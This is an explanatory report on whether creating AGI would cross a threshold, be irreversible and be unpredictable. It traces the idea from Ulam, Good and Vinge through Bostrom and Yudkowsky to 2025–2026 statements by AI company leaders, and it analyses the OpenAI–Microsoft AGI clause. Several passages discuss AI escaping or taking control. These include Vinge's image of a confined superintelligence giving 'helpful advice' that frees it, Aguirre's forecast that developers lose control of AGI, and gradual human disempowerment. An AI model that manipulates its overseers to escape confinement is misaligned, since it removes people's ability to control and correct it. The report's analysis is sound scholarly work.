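# Whether Creating Artificial General Intelligence Would Be Irreversible and Unpredictable

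## Three claims in one: a threshold, no way back, and no way to foresee

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about the exact definition and about how close existing systems come to it. Many of them nevertheless believe, as do company founders and science fiction writers, that creating AGI would cross a threshold, that the world could not go back afterwards, and that nobody can foresee the consequences beforehand.

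That sentence contains three claims. The threshold claim is that a small advance in AI, from just below AGI to just above it, would change the world disproportionately. The irreversibility claim is that people could not afterwards restore the world to its earlier state. The unpredictability claim is that people cannot foresee the consequences. Writers often assert all three at once, and readers then easily mistake an argument for one of them for an argument for all three.

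### What the terms mean

A program that plays chess better than any human may be unable to do anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrow AI, meaning AI that performs one specific task or a few very similar ones. The chatbots of 2026 are general-purpose by comparison, since the same system can translate a letter, write software and work on a theorem. That alone does not make a system AGI, because it could still do some of its tasks worse than an ordinary person.

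*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth) of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories, and excludes physical skills. Other researchers reject this standard, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general.

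Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. A system could be AGI without coming anywhere near that level. The two are easy to confuse because many dramatic claims about AGI are really claims about superintelligence, combined with an assumption that AGI would soon lead to it.

Transformative AI means AI with very large effects on society, usually compared to those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whether or not it resembles a human mind. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer the term to AGI because AI could have effects on that scale without reaching human-level ability. They also note that a technology can have extreme effects in one narrow area. Nuclear weapons changed warfare and international relations but have few economic uses.

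Several other kinds of AI could matter as much as AGI and, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, might arrive before or after it. One is "recursive AI", which would carry out all AI research and development without human input. Another is "replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. A system might automate AI research while still lacking some ability that every adult has. The acceleration that people associate with AGI would then start before AGI existed, and AGI would not be the threshold to watch.

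In the claim about AGI, a "threshold" is a level at which a small further step makes a disproportionately large difference. Water cooled from five degrees Celsius to one is still liquid, but cooling it a couple of degrees more turns it to ice. Regulators use the word differently. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers some action when a risk exceeds it. A speed limit is a threshold in this second sense, since nothing happens to the car itself when it goes one kilometre per hour over.

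### Where AI stands in December 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers generated by an unreleased model. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the papers addressed more than 370 open problems and that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. In late November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists the claimed proof among five developments from a single week.

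Mathematics is the most striking case but not the only one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that AI systems now write software more capably and efficiently than the vast majority of engineers, and that AI has begun to contribute to its own development. In the printed speech, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), he adds that researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to operate laboratory equipment remotely, and that most of these uses rely on the same underlying model. Clark has an obvious interest in presenting his company's products as important, but the mathematical results do not depend on his testimony.

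Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the standard of a well-educated adult to systems from 2024 and 2025. They fail because they would have to match such an adult across the full range of abilities, and their abilities were very uneven. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, scored 57 per cent overall in 2025 and zero on storing long-term memories. Those scores are now out of date, but the unevenness still helps to explain why informed people can disagree about whether the same system has crossed the threshold.

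### Why the three claims are independent

Everyday cases show that the three properties don't always occur together. A house fire is irreversible, but its outcome is predictable. A chess game between good players is unpredictable, but they can reset the pieces and play again. Ageing is irreversible but has no threshold, since people don't become old on a particular birthday. A few more examples would cover every possible combination.

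| Case | Is there a threshold? | Can people undo it? | Can people foresee the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A house fire | Yes, ignition | No | Yes |
| A dropped glass | Yes, the force that breaks it | No | No, not where the pieces land |
| Water freezing | Yes, the freezing point | Yes | Yes |
| A traffic jam | Yes, a critical density of cars | Yes | No, not how far it will spread |
| Ageing | No | No | Yes, in outline |
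| A language changing over centuries | No | No | No |
| A game of chess | No | Yes, the players can replay it | No |
| A dimmer turning up a lamp | No | Yes | Yes |

Since all eight combinations occur, none of the three properties follows from the other two. Showing that AGI would be a threshold therefore does not establish whether people could reverse it.

The answers in the table depend on how finely one describes the case. Nobody can predict where each ember of a burning house will fall, but the winner of a game between a grandmaster and a beginner is foreseeable. Thresholds also depend on the time scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world output and war-making capacity over some four thousand years, and the industrial revolution appears on the graph as a sharp bend. In Britain it took about a century, and a weaver who lived through part of it would have struggled to name the year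 the world crossed a line. So anyone who calls AGI a threshold should specify the time scale, and anyone who calls its consequences unpredictable should specify which ones.

People who write about AI hold some of these mixed positions. Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that this reliance undermines human control. That could happen gradually, without a threshold, and still be very hard to undo. Clark announces a turning point and then forecasts faster science, great wealth and potentially great peril. He evidently believes that we can cross a threshold and still foresee a good deal of what follows.

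The claims are independent, but they affect each other's importance when people must decide whether to build AGI. If people could undo the step, its unpredictability would be much less worrying, because they could try AGI and withdraw it if the results were bad. Irreversibility would be easier to accept if they could foresee the results and decide in advance whether they wanted them. If AGI is both irreversible and unpredictable, people get one attempt with little to guide it. The threshold claim matters for timing, because a sharp threshold gives people a last moment to stop and think, provided they can recognise it, whereas gradual change may never include such a moment.

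### Bostrom's separation of 1998

The mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a 1993 essay, under the name "the singularity". *Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin and colleagues, 2013) reprints an exchange from five years after the essay, in which a number of writers commented on his concept. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observed that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, had used the word for at least three distinct things. The first, which he called Verticality, is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. The second, Superintelligence, is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. The third, Unpredictability, is a point beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

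Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom found it unclear whether all three were part of the definition of the singularity. If superhuman AI arrived and change became extremely fast, but people had foreseen much of what followed, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but he wanted it answered so that people would not talk past one another.

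Verticality and Superintelligence are both candidates for a threshold, one in the speed of change and the other in the ability of machines. Bostrom thought they were separable, at least to some degree, because nanotechnology, the manufacture of things molecule by molecule, would make progress very fast by the standards of the time even without superintelligence. Irreversibility is not on the list, but it appears later in his comment, where he imagines "tracks", courses of development that the world would follow to a fixed end once it was on them. The values of the people who created the superintelligence would determine which end. Such a future would be irreversible and, to anyone who knew those values, partly foreseeable, which is another of the mixed positions.

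In his reply, Vinge (1998) narrowed his definition. He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence and kept only two statements as his starting point: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible prospect, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had chosen the word "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, where it means a place at which some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite.

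Common usage has since shifted towards speed, which Vinge treated as incidental. Clark uses "singularity" for a drastic increase in the pace of science and technology, until people find it hard to keep up, and Kahn defines it in much the same way. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they granted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe's figures for the year are also about speed. New sign-ups rose by 50 per cent on the year before, and the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service more than doubled. Such figures are decent evidence for a milder version of Verticality, but they have no bearing on whether the change is permanent, and a trend that a payments company can chart month by month is hardly impossible to foresee.

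### Two senses of "unpredictable"

People call a thing unpredictable when nobody knows how it will turn out, and also when nobody could know. The contents of a sealed envelope are unknown until someone opens it. But on the standard account of quantum mechanics, no amount of further information would reveal in advance when a particular radioactive atom will decay.

Bostrom had the stronger sense in mind, and he stressed that it is a strong claim because it implies that people know little about the world after the singularity and that "such knowledge cannot be had". He doubted the second point even if superintelligence and very fast change both came about.

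The two senses call for different evidence. A long record of failed forecasts is a good reason to think that people do not know what AGI would bring. It cannot show that they could not know, because a later forecaster may have a better method or more information. Establishing the stronger claim requires explaining what prevents prediction and why no method could overcome it, for example by arguing that a mind can never model a mind much more capable than itself. The distinction also affects whether research is worthwhile, since research can reduce ignorance but would be wasted on a question that has no discoverable answer.

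The strong sense of unpredictability also conflicts with the claim of irreversibility. "The world will never return to its earlier state" is a sweeping prediction about the world after AGI, and someone who holds that nothing can be known about that world has no grounds for making it. Holding both claims therefore requires a weaker kind of unpredictability, in which people are ignorant of most of what would follow but can still be fairly confident about a few things, including that the change would be permanent. Vinge's milder 1998 wording allows this, since progress can become harder to understand without becoming completely incomprehensible.

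The report next covers the history of the idea, the evidence for and against a threshold, the ways a change could become permanent, and the limits of foresight. It then covers the record of actual forecasts and the consequences for anyone who has to decide, and ends with a verdict on each of the three claims.

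## How writers have described the arrival of AGI as a one-way passage

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on early electronic computers. In *John von Neumann*, published the year after von Neumann died, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in the form people knew.

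The passage follows Ulam's description of von Neumann's fear that people might one day lose interest in science and turn to something else entirely, and none of it concerns thinking machines. Von Neumann's own published worry was about ordinary industry. *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) argued that the industrial revolution had always had a safety margin, because industry could keep spreading over more territory and larger political units, and that this margin had run out.

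It isn't certain that the word "singularity" was von Neumann's, since Ulam writes the sentence in his own voice, but both men would have known it as a technical term. Near an essential singularity, a mathematical function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. On the next page, Ulam compares von Neumann's political forecasting to "analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. That method cannot extend a function into an essential singularity. Ulam doesn't connect the two remarks, but together they come close to the later claim that forecasts must fail at some point. Von Neumann's forecasts also failed for more ordinary reasons. By Ulam's account, he correctly guessed most of the events leading to the Second World War, but wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

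In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962), a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. From then on, Good expected science to develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science ever had. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he would have bet against it.

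Three years later Good gave the idea its famous form. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. (Whether improvements would compound in this way depends on growth rates, which Good did not model.) The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people "need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

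Both halves of Good's sentence are weaker than people usually take them to be. "Need" means that people could leave further inventing to the machines, not that they would be unable to invent anything else or to switch the machines off. The proviso leaves open whether people could control the machine. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good did not assume people would know how to do this, since the machine would have to tell them. Barrat adds that writers who quote the passage usually drop the proviso, along with the opening sentence of Good's paper, in which Good declares that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

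Good (1965) thought he could foresee the design of the first ultraintelligent machine but not of those that followed. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he predicted that the first would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

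Good later changed his mind about whether this was desirable. In 1998 he wrote a third-person autobiographical note for a computing award, which Barrat found among his papers. In it, Good said that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should probably be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

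Vernor Vinge first used "the Singularity" in print in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The idea spread through his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In it, Vinge (1993) asserts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

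He described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, and he based his date mostly on its steady improvement over previous decades. Enthusiasts had been saying for three decades that thinking machines were thirty years away, so he gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

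Vinge supports his claim about the size of the change mainly with an analogy to the rise of humankind. Natural selection solves problems by trial and error in the world, over generations. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argues that minds able to run such experiments faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals. For rabbits, the rise of humankind has the properties that people now ascribe to AGI, since rabbits did not foresee it, do not control it and could not undo it. But the analogy is poor support for Vinge's suggestion that the change might happen "in the blink of an eye", because our ancestors took more than two million years to get from the first stone tools to the first cities.

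Vinge uses the same comparison to reject Good's proviso. He thinks a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also rejects two ways of keeping such a machine safe, both from the engineer Eric Drexler's proposals or close to them. The first is to confine it. Vinge compares the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, and says that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The second is to build in rules, but he argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker, and competitors would build the stronger one.

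Vinge thinks competition also makes the singularity impossible to prevent. If it can happen, he argues, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Whether people can avoid the singularity is a separate question from whether they could reverse it, just as an avoidable war can still do permanent damage. Vinge's claim also depends on the singularity being possible, and he describes what would happen if it were not. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most people at a 1992 workshop supposed, or if philosophers such as John Searle were right that programs cannot think, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful equipment and enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

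Vinge argues that the Singularity can't be stopped, but adds that people still start it and can set its initial conditions so that events go less badly than they might. He compares it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and concedes that nobody may know which nudge is the right one. This concession weakens his point considerably, because influence over the start is worth little to someone who can't tell what a given nudge will do.

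He nevertheless looked for a way to improve the outcome and proposed "intelligence amplification", the gradual joining of people with computers, as an easier route than pure AI. His proposed projects included mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments and portable devices with network access. He had hoped this route would also be clearly safer, but he ended up unsure. One reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Even in the best case he could imagine, in which humans become their own successors, he expected minds that merge, copy parts of themselves and change size, and he thought such an era too strange for our ideas of good and evil. Over the years, others have objected to the underlying argument that a lesser mind cannot anticipate a greater one.

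### Three schools that contradict each other

Others after Bostrom also sorted the meanings of "singularity". Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine and notes that Vinge's essay alone mixes several. The most influential classification is by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He distinguishes three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

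The first school, Accelerating Change, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. In its strong form, the school also holds that this growth follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, expects minds smarter than ours to make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong form holds that knowing what such a mind would do requires being at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky himself belong, holds that smarter minds would make still smarter ones. In its strong form, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as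 in a nuclear chain reaction, until intelligence reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims of the three views support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends today's curve for computer power past the arrival of superhuman AI to make a prediction for 2099. That contradicts both the Event Horizon view, under which no such prediction is possible, and the Intelligence Explosion view, under which progress would by then be far ahead of the old curve. Those two views also conflict with each other, since "intelligence will rise until it hits physical limits" is itself a prediction about the world after superhuman minds exist. Anyone who uses the word "Singularity" for all three views at once therefore contradicts themselves, unless they keep to the core claims.

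None of the three schools is about irreversibility, and none of Sandberg's nine meanings is defined by it. The writers who sorted these ideas most carefully found arguments about speed, feedback and foresight, and mostly took for granted that the change would be permanent.

### A horizon already behind us

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). The rest of the essay is much calmer. He expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit" and living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". He predicts that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes, although intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant.

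Altman seems to use "event horizon" to mean that the arrival of superintelligence is no longer in doubt. He says the least likely part of the work is done, since the scientific insights behind existing models will carry the field very far. He doesn't mean Yudkowsky's event horizon, because he makes predictions about what lies beyond it, some with dates. He predicts systems with novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

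An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing can escape. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the time, so Altman's image suits a change that is gradual but irreversible. He also says progress follows one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This image fits less well, because an exponential looks that way from every point and so gives no reason to place a horizon in 2025 rather than 1995. If there is a special point, it must lie in what the technology does to the world, and Altman doesn't say what became impossible to undo.

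TechRound, a business news site, explained Altman's phrase as a point of no return and took it to imply that AI's course was no longer fully under human control, though it acknowledged that Altman had not said so. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he thought Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

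Altman's position had shifted by the end of 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. A week later, according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the world was on the eve of the singularity and asked for common limits on how fast AI can improve itself. This need not conflict with the earlier claim that the world is past the event horizon, since an astronaut who has crossed a black hole's horizon can still be on the way to the singularity inside. The proposed limits are harder to reconcile with that image, because the astronaut cannot stop halfway, and limits before each step make sense only if people can still decline to take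 it.

### A new species and a rite of passage

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI policy, writes in the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* of his essay *Keep the Future Human* that building full AGI would add to the Earth "a new species of intelligence", more capable than our own. He says that prediction is very difficult, but he makes several predictions because he thinks some of the dynamics are well understood. He predicts that developers would lose control of at least some AGI systems, that rival powers might go to war over them, and that AGI would lead to superintelligence, which would end the period in which humans run the world.

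Aguirre gives an argument for permanence, which too few writers in this literature do. In his example, an executive whose competitors use AI advisers must use them too. The advice is repeatedly good and comes faster than anyone can check it, until the executive's job consists of approving it. Nobody has seized control, yet people could then no more turn the systems off, he says, than they can turn off the oil companies, the internet or capitalism. The comparison is apt but also shows a limit to his argument, since people have regulated oil companies and broken one up. Aguirre grants that a world of powerful independent AI might even be a good place for humans, though it would not belong to them. Unlike Vinge, he ties this outcome to "our present course" and believes people can choose another.

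Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses a more hopeful image in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates to 26 January. He calls the coming period a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country around 2027, and to consider how a national security adviser would view this. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and Amodei thought it might be only a year or two from building its own successors without human help.

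Amodei thinks the passage itself is inevitable. He denies that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. He also admits that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, so he does not treat the date as inevitable. His fellow founder Jack Clark also combines the idea of a one-way passage with the view that people can influence the outcome. Clark titled his October lecture to the IMF "Inside the Event Horizon", which implies that there is no way back. The title fits oddly with the lecture's focus, which his introduction to the printed text describes as how people could share AI's benefits if they exercised foresight and restraint.

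Other insiders were gloomier. In September, according to the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind", and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry because he feared that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed builder at a large laboratory who told her that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and would permanently disempower humanity, an outcome he preferred to extinction. Teslo accepts that the singularity now looks real, but she objects to the resigned manner of someone for whom other people have already decided the matter.

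Her objection has some force, because people who are building a technology are not neutral when they say nobody can stop it. Parekh, who collected fourteen such statements from American laboratories, found that Chinese developers are not writing similar essays. Developers can evidently build advanced AI without describing it as a one-way passage.

### What each image asserts

From Good onwards, these images mostly describe superintelligence, so they apply to AGI only if AGI leads to superintelligence. The table groups them by the claim each writer uses them to make.

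| Image | Writer | No return? | No foresight? | No control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential singularity | Ulam | Yes | Hinted at | Not claimed |
| Last invention | Good, 1965 | Not claimed | Only about later machines | Left open |
| Rise of humankind | Vinge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avalanche | Vinge | Yes | Largely | Yes, once it has started |
| Event horizon | Yudkowsky, on Vinge's view | Not claimed | Yes | Not claimed |
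| Event horizon | Altman, 2025 | Yes | No | Not claimed |
| New species | Aguirre | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rite of passage | Amodei | Yes | Only in part | No |

Yudkowsky and Altman use "event horizon" to mean different things. Yudkowsky means a limit on what people can foresee, while Altman means a line they cannot recross. Someone who reads the phrase in a newspaper cannot tell which is meant, and may well conclude that AGI would be both unpredictable and irreversible.

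"Point of no return", the phrase journalists used, is the narrowest of these expressions. It comes from aviation, where it means the point on a flight after which the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to go back. The pilot can calculate it before take-off, and after passing it still has full control and a choice of where to land. Taken literally, the phrase means only that the passage is irreversible.

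Calling AGI a "new species" makes the strongest claim about control, but being a species does not make anything permanent. People have driven many species to extinction, some without trying. AGI would be hard to remove because of its greater capability, which is the other half of Aguirre's description. His argument from dependence applies even without the comparison to a species, because a company can come to rely on software that is neither alive nor smarter than its staff, and find a few years later that nobody remembers how to do the work without it.

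## Whether AGI is a threshold that can be recognised and that matters

Writers who describe the creation of AGI as irreversible seldom explain how anyone would know that it had happened. AGI is a useful threshold only if people can tell when a system has reached it and reaching it changes something important. A threshold can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, everybody can recognise an eighteenth birthday, though the person is much the same the day after. Overfishing can push a stock of cod past the point of recovery years before anyone notices.

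### The definitions and their tests

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI attached no test to this definition. "Most" could refer to kinds of job, hours worked or wages paid, and "work" could include physical jobs such as plumbing or only what people do at a desk. Fortune (2025) summarised the definition as cognitive tasks that a system does as well as a human or better, which excludes plumbing and requires the system only to match people, not outperform them.

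The economic value of tasks also changes over time. When machines can do a task cheaply, it soon stops being worth much, and people move to other work. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and machines now do most of that work faster than people ever did. By the standards of 1800, then, machinery has gone a long way towards outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Farm machinery isn't considered AGI, partly because people usually operate it, but anyone applying OpenAI's definition still has to fix the list of tasks at some date, and the charter doesn't specify one.

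*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by how well they perform and how general they are, instead of setting a single threshold. An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A chess engine can earn a high rank as a narrow system, but a general system must perform at that level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to earn the same rank.

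Morris and colleagues classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. They thought that Competent AGI came closest to what earlier writers had meant by AGI, and that reaching it might set off rapid social change. Their scale therefore still has a suspected threshold in the middle. They rated systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone deployed them, because laws and customs can keep a capable system out of use. They described what a good set of tests would look like but did not build one.

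Hendrycks and colleagues assembled tests for ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence based on a century of psychological testing. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, less than half of what GPT-5 scored two years later. The total makes progress easy to follow, but it can mislead because speed and memory storage count equally, at ten points each. A system could score 90 and still be unable to remember what it had learned about a job the day before.

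### One model, several verdicts

At the start of 2026, people were arguing about whether Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models available, was already AGI. The policy writer Dean Ball had said that it basically was, or at least that it met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because Opus 4.5 could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. She did not think better instructions would fix this. AI agents could beat human experts at one-off tasks, but they were worse at learning on the job and remembering things flexibly over long periods, so they failed more often at open-ended projects.

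The table applies the definitions to that model. Only the second row records a published dispute. The other verdicts come from comparing each definition with the strengths and weaknesses Cotra described.

| Standard | What it requires | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "General" as opposed to "narrow" | Many different kinds of task | Passes |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Ball: yes. Cotra: no |
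| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Matching an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks | Passes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Depends on which tasks one counts |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Fails on long-term memory |

Opus 4.5 has since fallen well behind the best models. A stronger model would do better on several of these rows but might not pass the rest at the same time, because AI is jagged. The same system is superhuman at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy.

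In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, explains why jaggedness undermines the definitions. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, a system might have met all of them at about the same time, and the differences in wording would hardly have mattered.

Suppose AI reaches the human level on ten abilities, one after another. It meets a definition of AGI that requires *most* of them when it reaches the sixth, and a definition that requires *all* of them when it reaches the tenth. If the first nine abilities arrive between 2022 and 2027 and the last arrives in 2040, two people who agree on every test result can still date AGI at least thirteen years apart. Similar disagreements already exist. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others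 still put it a decade or more away.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI was judged to have attained AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which by November 2023 had six members, including Toner, would determine when the company had attained AGI. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system.

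The board could therefore have cut off Microsoft, the company's largest backer, by declaring that a machine was AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and, Fortune reports, worried about a premature declaration.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete test. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, AGI would require systems that generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about 100 billion dollars. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The test measured commercial success more than intelligence, so an unimpressive system could pass if it was marketed well, and a system that cured cancer would fail if the cure was given away. The test was also less definite than the figure suggested, because the wording Willison quotes refers to systems with "the ability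 to generate" the profits, and people can disagree about whether a system has that ability before it makes any money.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft under which OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) dates the next amendment to 27 April, and the new terms are on Microsoft's site.

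| Provision | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
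| Panel to verify AGI | Yes | Not mentioned |

The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison inferred the clause's removal from the statement that the revenue payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The inference holds for the payments, which now stop on a calendar date whatever OpenAI builds. Some provision about AGI may survive in the part that covers research methods, which neither company has described.

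OpenAI and Microsoft, both with excellent lawyers, tried a board vote, a profit target and a panel of experts, and then settled on dates. This is good evidence that AGI is hard to recognise in a way that both sides of a contract will accept. It is much weaker evidence about whether AGI matters, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI, for example, wanted to sell its models through Microsoft's rivals.

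Another of OpenAI's commitments depends on recognising when AGI is near. In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise doesn't require an exact test for AGI, as long as people can agree on rough probabilities. But someone has to invoke it, and a rival can always say that the other project isn't close enough.

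OpenAI has since moved away from the term "AGI", which Altman called "not a super useful term" in August 2025. The Decoder reports that a few months later he and Pachocki said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. The day before the new Microsoft terms, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out how OpenAI would pursue its mission. It mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. It omits the promise to step aside, though Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

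### Who gains from the story

Hanna and Bender (2025), who criticise the industry from outside, argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the finances of the people who offer them or the mystique of fringe ideologies. The contract is a fair example, since it bases its definition on investors' profits, which few people other than investors would have reason to do.

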